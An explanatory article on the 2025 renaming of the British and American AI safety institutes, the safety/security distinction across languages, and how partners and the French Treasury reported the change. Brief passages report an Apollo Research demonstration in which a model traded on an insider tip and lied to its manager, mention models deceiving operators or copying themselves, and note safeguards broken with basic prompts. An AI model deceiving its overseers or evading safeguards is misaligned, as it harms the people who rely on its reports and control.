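# How Other Countries Received the 2025 Renaming of the British and American AI Safety Institutes

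## The two words and the institutes before February 2025

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises the state on their risks, usually without the power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and a year later they and eight partners formed an international network. On 14 February 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

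The British renaming replaced "safety" with "security", which has a different meaning in English. Several partner countries use a language whose ordinary word covers both, such as German *Sicherheit* or Spanish *seguridad*, so the old and new British names are usually translated identically. Partner governments have said little in public about either renaming, and most accounts of their reactions are therefore inferences from what their institutes did, or the opinions of journalists and commentators.

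### Safety and security in English

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), three computer scientists at Ohio State University, distinguish the two terms by intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attack. A diagnostic system that misreads an X-ray because of stray marks in the image has a safety problem. If somebody has planted false examples in its training data so that it learns wrong diagnoses, it has a security problem. The remedies also differ. A checksum, a short number computed from a message, reveals errors caused by random noise during transmission, but an attacker who alters the message can recompute the checksum. The sender needs a code made with a secret key to protect against an attacker.

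Safety and security can also be distinguished by the direction of the harm. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines safety as preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security as preventing hostile people from harming the system. The paper points out that older industries have long kept the two apart. For example, states negotiated over nuclear safety, which concerns accidents, separately from nuclear security, which concerns malicious actors. Engineers can often estimate the risk of an accident from past frequencies, but security specialists plan for the worst case because an attacker may be able to reliably trigger a fault that would occur by chance only once in a million times.

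The two tests classify the X-ray and the poisoned data the same way, but they differ on a person who asks a chatbot for help making a biological weapon. The hostile intent makes this a matter of security, while the direction of harm, from the AI system to the public, makes it a matter of safety. If the person must first trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, those safeguards have failed as security even if the model's answer is useless, a point that Qi and colleagues make about chatbots that give naive instructions for bombs. Lin and colleagues therefore place much of the misuse of AI where the two fields overlap.

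English usage has not settled the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), guided by more than 100 experts, defines a safe system in its glossary as one unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. It limits security to resilience against technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Under those definitions, the weapon is a safety issue. In political English, where "security" often means national security, most people would call it a security issue.

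Researchers and officials in the United States disagreed in the same way. Qi and colleagues found that some authors treat security as a part of safety and at least one treats safety as a part of security. The National Science Foundation, which funds American research, excluded defence against adversaries from a programme on safe AI systems. The National AI Advisory Committee convened a panel that discussed the scope of the new US institute. Some speakers objected to expanded definitions of AI safety, while others answered that the institute could not meet its safety objectives without them.

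### The ordinary words in six other languages

| Language | Ordinary word | What it covers | Words that can mark the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | *Sicherheit* | both | compounds such as *Informationssicherheit* (information security) |
| French | *sécurité* | both | *sûreté* |
| Spanish | *seguridad* | both | compounds such as *ciberseguridad* (cybersecurity) |
| Chinese | 安全 (*anquan*) | both | 安保 (*anbao*), protective security |
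| Japanese | 安全 (*anzen*) | mainly safety, but also part of the term for national security | the English loanwords セーフティ (*sēfuti*) and セキュリティ (*sekyuriti*) |
| Korean | 안전 (*anjeon*) | mainly safety | 보안 (*boan*), technical security; 안보 (*anbo*), national security |

Everyday reference works often treat "safety" and "security" as one idea. Global Symbols, an online library of communication symbols, has a single symbol for both under the entry *safety,security*, labelled *Sicherheit* in German, *sécurité* in French and *seguridad* in Spanish.

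These languages can sometimes separate safety from security. On the day of the British renaming, the Center for AI Policy described English as one of the few languages that distinguish the two, and gave Chinese as one that does not (*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, 2025). This is fair for Chinese and German if it refers only to the most common word. It fits Korean badly, because Korean speakers have *boan* and *anbo* as well as *anjeon*, and Japanese speakers can borrow both English words. French has *sûreté*, but nuclear engineers use it to mean safety and airport staff use it to mean security.

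Chinese commonly uses *anquan* for both safety and security, though it has a rarer word, *anbao*, for security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) opens with the British renaming and proposes that engineers write *anbao* for security and keep *anquan* for safety. Researchers now have to work out the intended meaning from context each time, because *anquan* already appears in the names of functional safety standards and in the titles of the laws on cybersecurity and data security. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, does not suggest that Chinese researchers are unaware of the distinction.

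In one of Zhao's examples, the makers of a self-driving car argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and changes the threshold at which the car's sensors register an object. If the review papers label this an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards was complete, without requesting an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao concedes that *anbao* sounds more like public administration than computing, and that official titles cannot change quickly.

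A careful writer can therefore show the difference in any of the six languages, but one who uses the usual word in Chinese or German will not.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The first of the institutes grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British government team that ministers announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. "Frontier" here means the most capable models at the time. On 2 November 2023, the last day of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), it was to examine models before and after their release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

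The UK government argued for a state body in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper. Most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The paper gave the institute three tasks: evaluating models, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. The institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release a model. Companies would take part voluntarily, and the leading ones had already promised the taskforce priority access to their systems.

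The United States was setting up its own institute at the same time. Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, welcomed the British body at its launch and promised that it would work in lockstep with a US AI Safety Institute, which the US government placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Singapore agreed to collaborate on testing. Germany was cooler in the statements that the UK government collected that day, saying that it was taking notice of the institute's founding with interest and looked forward to exploring cooperation.

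Other governments soon copied the model. By mid-2024, Japan and Singapore had institutes and the European Union had an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The statement declared a shared ambition to build an international network and make their technical methods compatible. In its press release, the UK government described the bodies the agreement would bring together as similar to its own institute.

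The network was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join at the launch, and Kenya joined without having signed. Members did not need a body with "safety institute" in its title. France, for example, joined before it announced INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, in January 2025. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) named safety and security side by side and set out four areas of joint work: sharing research, working towards common testing practices, developing shared ways of interpreting test results, and involving countries at every level of development.

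### What UK AISI tested under the name "safety"

The British government included misuse in "safety" from the start. In the institute's founding paper, it defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, and added that these "could be deliberate or accidental". It used "AI security" for the protection of AI systems against attackers who might disrupt them, damage them or steal from them, and stated that both subjects were in scope. By these 2023 definitions, a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a pathogen is a safety problem. It would also be an AI security problem only if somebody attacked the chatbot or its safeguards.

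The same paper listed four priorities for testing. The first was dual-use capabilities, which can help both honest and hostile users, and here the paper named cybercrime, biological and chemical science, and acquiring weapons. The second was effects on society, such as biased outputs and damage to trust in institutions. The third was the strength of safeguards, and the fourth was loss of control, for instance through models that deceive their operators or copy themselves. The institute also expected to draw on specialists from defence and national security.

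Its early work matched the list. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) narrowed the misuse programme to two workstreams, one on chemical and biological capabilities and one on offensive cyber capabilities. Researchers had begun work on both before the Bletchley summit. With the security firm Trail of Bits, they divided a cyberattack into tasks and had experts judge how well language models performed each one. The experts concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks. The accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. With the company Faculty AI, the team found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts.

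However, the institute's safety work also covered matters that few English speakers would call security. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model recommend careers for them. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when told that the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when told that they were less affluent. In another demonstration, the partner organisation Apollo Research had a model manage a fictional company's share portfolio under pressure. Although nobody in the simulation had attacked the model or asked it to break the law, it traded on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager.

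The results that followed were mostly about dangerous capabilities. In April 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute tested publicly available models for cyber skills, chemical and biological knowledge, safeguards and autonomous action, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). That autumn US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, before its release. They tested its biological and cyber capabilities, its ability to develop software and AI, and its safeguards.

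Neither list has a heading for bias or other social harms. That is only weak evidence of a shift in priorities, because the government had said in 2023 that it might study such effects partly after a model's release, from data on how people used it. The UK AI Safety Institute's description of itself on its first anniversary, three months before the renaming, is stronger evidence. It presented itself as an organisation for "understanding AI threats", and when it argued that AI safety was not science fiction, its first example was a cyberattack.

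Two interpretations of the later name changes draw on this history. The first is that the renamings removed subjects from the international agenda. The Center for AI Policy offered an early version of this view when it commented on the British renaming, which it saw as a sign of a potentially dangerous loss of breadth. The second, which is an inference from the definitions and tests of 2023 and 2024, is that the new names only made explicit a security focus that the word "safety" had left unclear.

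## What London and Washington changed, February to June 2025

Britain renamed its institute in the week of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the international series that began at Bletchley Park. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the summit's main declaration. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, as Meyer reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025).

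### Peter Kyle's announcement in Munich

On Friday 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. He argued in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, so the state had to deal with its risks. His opening examples were all of deliberate misuse: state-sponsored hackers were using AI to write malicious code, some people had used it to help plan violent acts, and thieves had stolen $25 million by impersonating bank officials with live deepfakes on a video call.

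Kyle said that the new name would match what most people expected of such an institute. Its staff, he said, were scientists who studied whether AI could help somebody develop chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it might undermine human control. They did not look into freedom of speech or decide what counted as bias. He said they had found that in 2024 models performed at PhD level for the first time on sets of questions in chemistry and biology, and that every model that the institute tested was vulnerable to attempts to get around its safeguards.

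Kyle was more direct in a television report that Brooksl made for the news company ITN. He said he was changing the name because he wanted to "be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". In his six or seven months as minister, he said, he had seen the institute work with companies to reduce chemical, biological and radiological dangers before they released their models. The explicitness reading, on which the new name only stated an existing focus on security, is therefore supported by the responsible minister's stated reason as well as by inference from the institute's early tests.

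The government described the change in three other texts. On the day of the speech it issued a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February Kyle made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), and wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology (Kyle, 2025). The speech and these three texts differ in how they treat bias, freedom of speech and the loss of human control over AI.

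| Text | Bias and freedom of speech | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, 14 February | Staff "are not looking into" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias | A current subject of research; losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" |
| Press release, 14 February | The institute "will not focus on" either | Absent |
| Written statement, 24 February | The institute's work "doesn't centre on" either; the department deals with bias elsewhere | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |
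| Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | The institute "will not focus on" either; the department deals with bias elsewhere | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |

In the speech and the written statement, Kyle used the present tense, describing an institute that already did not work on bias. If that was correct, the renaming did not narrow its work. The press release and the letter use the future tense, which sounds more like a decision to stop working on bias. The press release also includes Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change", so the government made both claims on the same day.

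### What the British government added, kept and excluded

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The first subject named for the team was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The government had announced that month that it would outlaw owning AI tools optimised for this purpose. Kyle told the Munich audience that reports of such material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, had quadrupled in a year. The press release also lists fraud as a crime that AI could enable. The institute's founding paper of 2023 had named cybercrime as a subject for testing, but a permanent team for ordinary crime was new.

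The government also announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced models. It is less clear how much of this was new. Kyle spoke of the work in Munich as a future plan, but ten days later, in the letter to Onwurah, he described a close collaboration that already existed. The institute had expected since 2023 to draw on defence specialists. The government named two further partners, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on protecting its computer systems.

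Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they were openly released. Earlier in the speech he had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and he credited American companies with taking security risks seriously. Britain would share the test results with its allies but would not discuss them in public. For partner governments, this was the most practical part of the announcement, because it offered them information they could not get elsewhere.

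Much of the institute's work stayed the same. It would keep testing models in cooperation with the companies that made them, and Kyle assured the conference that the tests were not a barrier to selling a product. It would also continue to study how people might lose control of AI. Kyle cited the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in 2025, and warned that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. Meyer mistakenly reported in *Fortune* that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for AI "running amok". The mistake is understandable because his article first appeared on the evening before the speech in Munich, and the press release does not mention control. Later accounts that rely on the press release alone may repeat it.

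A model can escape its operators' control without an attacker, so this is a safety problem by the test of intent that Lin and colleagues use. The British institute therefore kept one of the central subjects of AI safety under a name that, in ordinary English, does not cover it.

The government excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. In the written statement and the letter, Kyle said that his department dealt with these matters through other programmes. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. He did not describe either as a programme for testing the most advanced models, which was the institute's task, and he named no programme for freedom of speech.

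It is odd that he mentioned freedom of speech, because it was not among the four testing priorities the institute published in 2023. Meyer, a journalist, interpreted the revised mission as part of a British effort to align with President Donald Trump, whose administration opposed diversity and inclusion programmes and had rescinded the previous president's executive order on AI. If Meyer is right, the sentence about bias and free speech was partly a message to Washington. Kyle gave a different reason.

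### The objections and Ian Hogarth's reply

The exclusion of bias drew the most criticism in Britain. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, told The Independent that the change was a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that the government would leave the largest internet platforms to decide what data goes into AI models.

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, made the fullest case that the renaming removed subjects from the agenda. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* published most of his statement. Birtwistle accepted that governments must address threats to national security, and he praised fast action against the criminal misuse of AI. However, he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out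 of the renamed institute's scope. He said it was still necessary to understand how AI affects inequality, jobs and the environment. He argued that the government had promised to deal with a range of harms through the institute, and that it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them. He also pointed to earlier scandals over biased AI systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI.

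Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, took the British institute's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence. She wrote that attackers can exploit weaknesses in such models and may be able to extract the sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the signs that the British institute might investigate these dangers, but feared that it would examine the systems superficially "under the banner of security" and clear them for military use too early. She called for independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. She did not name a company, but the same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose model the British institute had tested the previous autumn. Another government unit negotiated that agreement, which concerned the use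 of AI in public services and science.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had already said in the press release that the "Institute's focus from the start has been on security". He added that the staff had always evaluated serious risks to the public, and that the criminal misuse team and the closer ties with the national security community were the next stage of that work. His statement answers Birtwistle's objection, since a body that never focused on bias has lost little by giving it up, but not Khlaaf's concern about how well the institute would do its security work.

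The UK AI Safety Institute's publications from before 2025 partly support Hogarth. Its published results on leading models, such as those in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), were overwhelmingly about dangerous capabilities. The institute had also designed its methods with misuse in mind. Its first-year review described experiments in which novices or computer science students attempt potentially harmful tasks with AI's help, so researchers can measure whether the model improves their performance.

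Other evidence from the same period contradicts him. Both Sunak's launch announcement and the founding paper had included effects on society in the institute's remit. UK AISI announced in its third progress report, in February 2024, that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts. This was a senior appointment for an organisation with 23 technical researchers. The institute's experiment on biased career advice dates from the same month. According to Meyer, the institute also invited applications for grants to research societal risks, including the manipulation of public opinion and the danger that AI in transport or emergency services could reinforce social biases.

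Hogarth's claim therefore holds for the focus of the institute's published tests, but not for its whole scope, since an institute can concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks and still employ people to study discrimination. Birtwistle was talking about that wider scope, and on this evidence he was right too. The government did narrow the remit, although what it removed had never been central to the institute's tests of leading models.

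Hogarth's claim also depends on a change in what the government meant by "security". Under the institute's 2023 definitions, it had focused mainly on safety from the start, and only its tests of safeguards were clearly security work. In 2025 the government used "security" to cover threats to citizens and the state, so most of the same work now counted as security.

Some observers did not think the institute had become narrower. *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, described a "broadened role" because the institute would now watch for fraud and child sexual abuse as well as the most extreme risks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, criticised the government from the opposite side to Birtwistle. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance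 to Champion Global AI Solutions*, would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using the technology, and complained that ministers were "doubling down" on a focus on narrow risks. Her complaint gives Hogarth some support, since it assumes that the institute already had this focus before the renaming.

### Howard Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

In early 2025, the American institute had no part in the Paris summit and narrowly avoided deep cuts by the Trump administration, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. Two people familiar with the matter told Axios that officials were considering the name in that title. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. Anonymous accounts of a draft are weak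 evidence of what the administration finally intended, but they suggest it was willing to consider a new name that kept the word "safety".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was still using the word "safe" in public a week before the official announcement. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said at an awards ceremony on 27 May that people would want a place to go to ask "Is this a safe model?" He added that the government was not going to regulate AI.

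On 3 June Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (US Department of Commerce, 2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick said that for too long people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), a commentator at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory" and concluded that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

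The department gave the renamed centre six tasks:

- developing guidelines for the security of AI systems with other parts of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and helping industry to write voluntary standards;
- making voluntary agreements with AI developers and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assessing American and rival AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
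- looking for security flaws and hostile foreign influence in rival countries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system;
- coordinating tests with other agencies, among them the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies;
- representing American interests abroad, which includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards.

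Much of this continued the institute's earlier work. It stayed inside NIST, and it had already written guidelines and tested models under voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to such tests, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. Lutnick's complaint about regulation fits the institute poorly, because it had relied on companies' cooperation.

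The centre's tests would focus on a narrower set of risks, described as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The British institute was already testing for the same dangers. However, the American statement does not mention people losing control of AI, and the word "demonstrable" could exclude a danger that researchers mostly expect in the future. Lutnick did not mention bias or other social harms either. Unlike Kyle, he did not announce that he was excluding them, and the words "such as" leave the list open, so any claim that the department dropped these subjects in June 2025 is an inference from their absence. Under President Joe Biden, the institute had described its work somewhat differently. In March 2024 its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke of reducing the risks of models and of using watermarks to let people tell synthetic content from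 real content, according to Nextgov.

Nextgov identified the campaign against foreign regulation as a new international focus. Kelly's institute had also worked with other countries, but to help companies operate globally on equal terms. The June 2025 statement does not mention allies or the international network that the United States had launched in San Francisco seven months earlier. It treats other countries as competitors, possible sources of compromised software, or regulators. Kyle, by contrast, had promised in Munich to share test results with allies.

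Lutnick did not name the governments whose rules he had in mind. The European Commission, a founding member of the network, enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, which applies to American companies that sell AI in Europe. The centre's new task, as worded, could therefore bring it into conflict with one of its partners, though Lutnick did not say so.

American commentators disagreed about the significance of the change, much as British ones had. In a second article, a month after the announcement, Carvao (2025) argued that it marked a turn from a vision of AI governance that emphasised long-term risks and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and global competition first. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, said in a comment published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's "core mission"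 would continue under a new name, and that this reflected support from both parties. The list of tasks partly fits both accounts. The technical work on dangerous capabilities continued, but the department attached it to a policy of competition with other countries.

The new American name emphasises standards and innovation and contains neither "safety" nor "security". Only the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, although people often describe the two renamings as a single move from safety to security. The American centre's work did move in that direction, since most of its tasks involve national security. Translation into a language with one word for both "safety" and "security" can hide the British change but not the American one.

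### The NIST consortium and the centre's present remit

The word "safety" remained for another year in the name of a related body, the AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST had founded it to bring companies, universities and other organisations into its work on measuring and testing AI. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members to join the more than 280 organisations it had brought together. The consortium would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI, and promote the use of American AI systems.

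NIST described this as an expansion. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, the agency said that much of the earlier work would continue and listed security among the subjects it hoped to develop further. The amended agreement also specifies what members may say in public about their role. They may describe their aim as the "innovative and secure" development and use of AI, wording that does not include "safe".

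Outsiders cannot easily check whether the work changed. FedScoop, a news site about technology in the US government, noted in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. FedScoop saw the new name as part of a continuing trend away from safety under Trump, and traced the change to the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which had recommended that the consortium develop measurement science to promote AI.

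The consortium's six task groups cover more than security. One is an earlier group on chemical and biological security that NIST restarted. Another is to develop tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, and three others deal with testing methods, draft standards and the documentation of AI systems. The sixth, which has "Bias Effects" in its title, will work with IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. It will study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, with the stated purpose of letting intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Bias therefore remains on NIST's agenda, but this group is concerned with whether analysts can rely on a model, whereas Birtwistle was concerned with how biased systems treat the public.

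The consortium also remains open to organisations outside the United States, even though the centre has the task of resisting some foreign regulation. NIST encourages them to apply, subject to screening.

The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in US law (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). By 12 October journalists were calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order probably explains the new name, though NIST gives no reason on its page about the centre.

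The new name has hardly changed the centre's remit. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists the six tasks of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and small changes to the names of the centre's partners inside NIST. It keeps the focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks and the instruction to guard against foreign regulation. NIST still uses the abbreviation CAISI for some assessments that the centre completed under its previous name. The consortium has kept "AI" in its title, but NIST now invites applicants to help build a measurement science for "super intelligence".

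The centre's importance to the administration appears to have grown. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. More than a year after the department removed "safety" from the centre's name, Reuters still described it as a unit that evaluates advanced models for "safety and capabilities" and has a role in testing them before deployment.

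## How the new names were translated and reported abroad, 2025

The British renaming was harder to translate than the American one. The US Department of Commerce replaced nearly the whole name of its institute, so translators only had to translate the new name. The British government changed only "Safety" to "Security", and many languages use the same word for both. In those languages, a literal translation of "The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute" gives the same name twice.

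### One sentence in six languages

Using the most usual word for each term, a translator would write:

| Language | Translation | Does the contrast survive? |
|---|---|---|
| German | *Das KI-Sicherheitsinstitut wird zum KI-Sicherheitsinstitut.* | No |
| French | *L'Institut de la sécurité de l'IA devient l'Institut de la sécurité de l'IA.* | No |
| Spanish | *El Instituto de Seguridad de la IA pasa a ser el Instituto de Seguridad de la IA.* | No |
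| Chinese | 人工智能安全研究所更名为人工智能安全研究所。 (*Rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo gengming wei rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo.*) | No |
| Japanese | AI安全研究所がAIセキュリティ研究所になる。 (*AI anzen kenkyūjo ga AI sekyuriti kenkyūjo ni naru.*) | Yes |
| Korean | AI 안전연구소가 AI 보안연구소로 바뀐다. (*AI anjeon yeonguso-ga AI boan yeonguso-ro bakkwinda.*) | Yes |

The first four sentences look like printing errors because the institute has the same name before and after the verb. A translator can fix them by using a rarer or more specific word, but any such word changes the meaning.

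German could distinguish the old name from the new by translating "safety" as *Betriebssicherheit* (safe operation) and "security" as *Informationssicherheit* (information security). But information security means protecting data and computers, and the work Peter Kyle announced in Munich also covered chemical weapons, fraud and images of child sexual abuse. *Nationale Sicherheit* (national security) would cover the weapons but not the fraud. The Spanish *ciberseguridad* (cybersecurity) is also too narrow. Nuclear specialists who write in Spanish use *seguridad física* (physical security) for protection against theft and sabotage, but the phrase sounds odd when applied to software.

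French has the neatest way to distinguish the two names: *L'Institut de la sûreté de l'IA devient l'Institut de la sécurité de l'IA*. A nuclear engineer would understand this correctly, but someone who works at an airport might think the name had changed from security to safety. In Chinese, the second name could contain *anbao*, the word Zhao recommends for security, but many readers would associate it with guards and public events.

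Japanese and Korean translators can keep the contrast between "safety" and "security" with common words, but they have to be more specific than the British government was. The English word "security" covers both protecting computers and defending the state. A Korean translator must choose between *boan*, which suggests the first, and *anbo*, which means the second. Cyberattacks fit *boan*, biological weapons fit *anbo*, and fraud fits neither very well. In Japanese, *sekyuriti* suggests computers and locked buildings, while *anzen hoshō* means national security. Readers in both languages would notice the name change, but they might get too narrow an idea of the institute's new work.

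The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had not agreed on equivalents for the two words. In their mission statement of November 2024, they recognised the importance of "cultural and linguistic diversity" and aimed for a common technical understanding of AI safety risks, but they did not define either word.

### How the French Treasury reported the change

The French Treasury (Direction générale du Trésor) has an economic service in London that compiles *Brèves numériques*, a series of briefs on British digital policy. The service's staff handled the British institute's name in three different ways within about six months.

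The brief covering February 2025 uses the ordinary French word *sécurité* in its table of contents, under the title *Le Royaume-Uni renomme son Institut de la sécurité de l'IA* ("The United Kingdom renames its AI safety/security institute"). Somebody who read only this line would learn that the name had changed, but not how, because the French phrase fits the old and new names equally well.

In the article itself, the staff left both names in English and reported that the "AI Safety Institute" had become the "AI Security Institute" on 14 February. They explained that the British government wanted the institute to concentrate on the risks that AI poses for national security and crime, and that a new team would work closely with the British interior ministry. A French reader who knew no English could therefore learn the purpose of the change, even though the names would mean little.

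The UK government's press release had said that the institute "will not focus on" bias or freedom of speech. The Direction générale du Trésor's article used slightly stronger wording, saying that the institute *ne travaillera plus* ("will no longer work") on them, which implies that it had done so before. But the article also reported that while some people in the sector regretted the decision, others pointed out that the institute had never dealt with such risks, as its chair, Ian Hogarth, had confirmed.

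French officials reported both the narrowing reading and the explicitness reading within a few weeks of the renaming. But their brief summarises a British debate, with links to the British press release and a British news article about Full Fact's objections. It does not say what France thought of the change or whether it mattered for INESIA, the French institute, so it is not an official French response. Like the press release, it does not mention the loss of human control over AI.

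Elsewhere in the same brief, the ordinary word *sécurité* was ambiguous in a passage unrelated to the institute's name. The staff explained that Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration partly because the declaration lacked guarantees on *les sujets de sécurité*. A reader cannot tell from that phrase alone whether the British were worried about accidents, hostile states or both.

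By the summer, the staff were using the English name for most purposes, including when they reported that the British government had allocated £240 million to the institute. But in an item on the Franco-British summit of 10 July, the Direction générale du Trésor (2025) announced a partnership between *nos instituts de la sécurité de l'IA (INESIA et AISI)*, "our AI safety/security institutes". The staff had used the same French label for the British institute in February, and they now applied it to the French institute too. Britain had kept the initials AISI, so using them alone would also have hidden the change in any language.

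The same summer brief has an item on the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, which is mostly a safety subject by Lin and colleagues' test of intent. The French heading describes the fund as a project of the "AI Security Institute" on *la sécurité de l'IA*. A French reader would probably take *sécurité* as a translation of "Security", although it was also the series' usual word for safety. In an earlier issue, the Direction générale du Trésor had used *sécurité* to translate "Safety" in the title of the *International AI Safety Report*.

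The staff did not use *sûreté* to separate the two names. Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, had once used adjectives to distinguish "safe" from "secure". In a French release about the Bletchley summit, it translated the title of President Biden's executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI with the words *sûrs, sécurisés et fiables*. This works well in a list, but *sécurisé* usually describes something that somebody has protected, such as a payment or a website, and it does not supply a noun for the name of an institute that studies weapons and crime.

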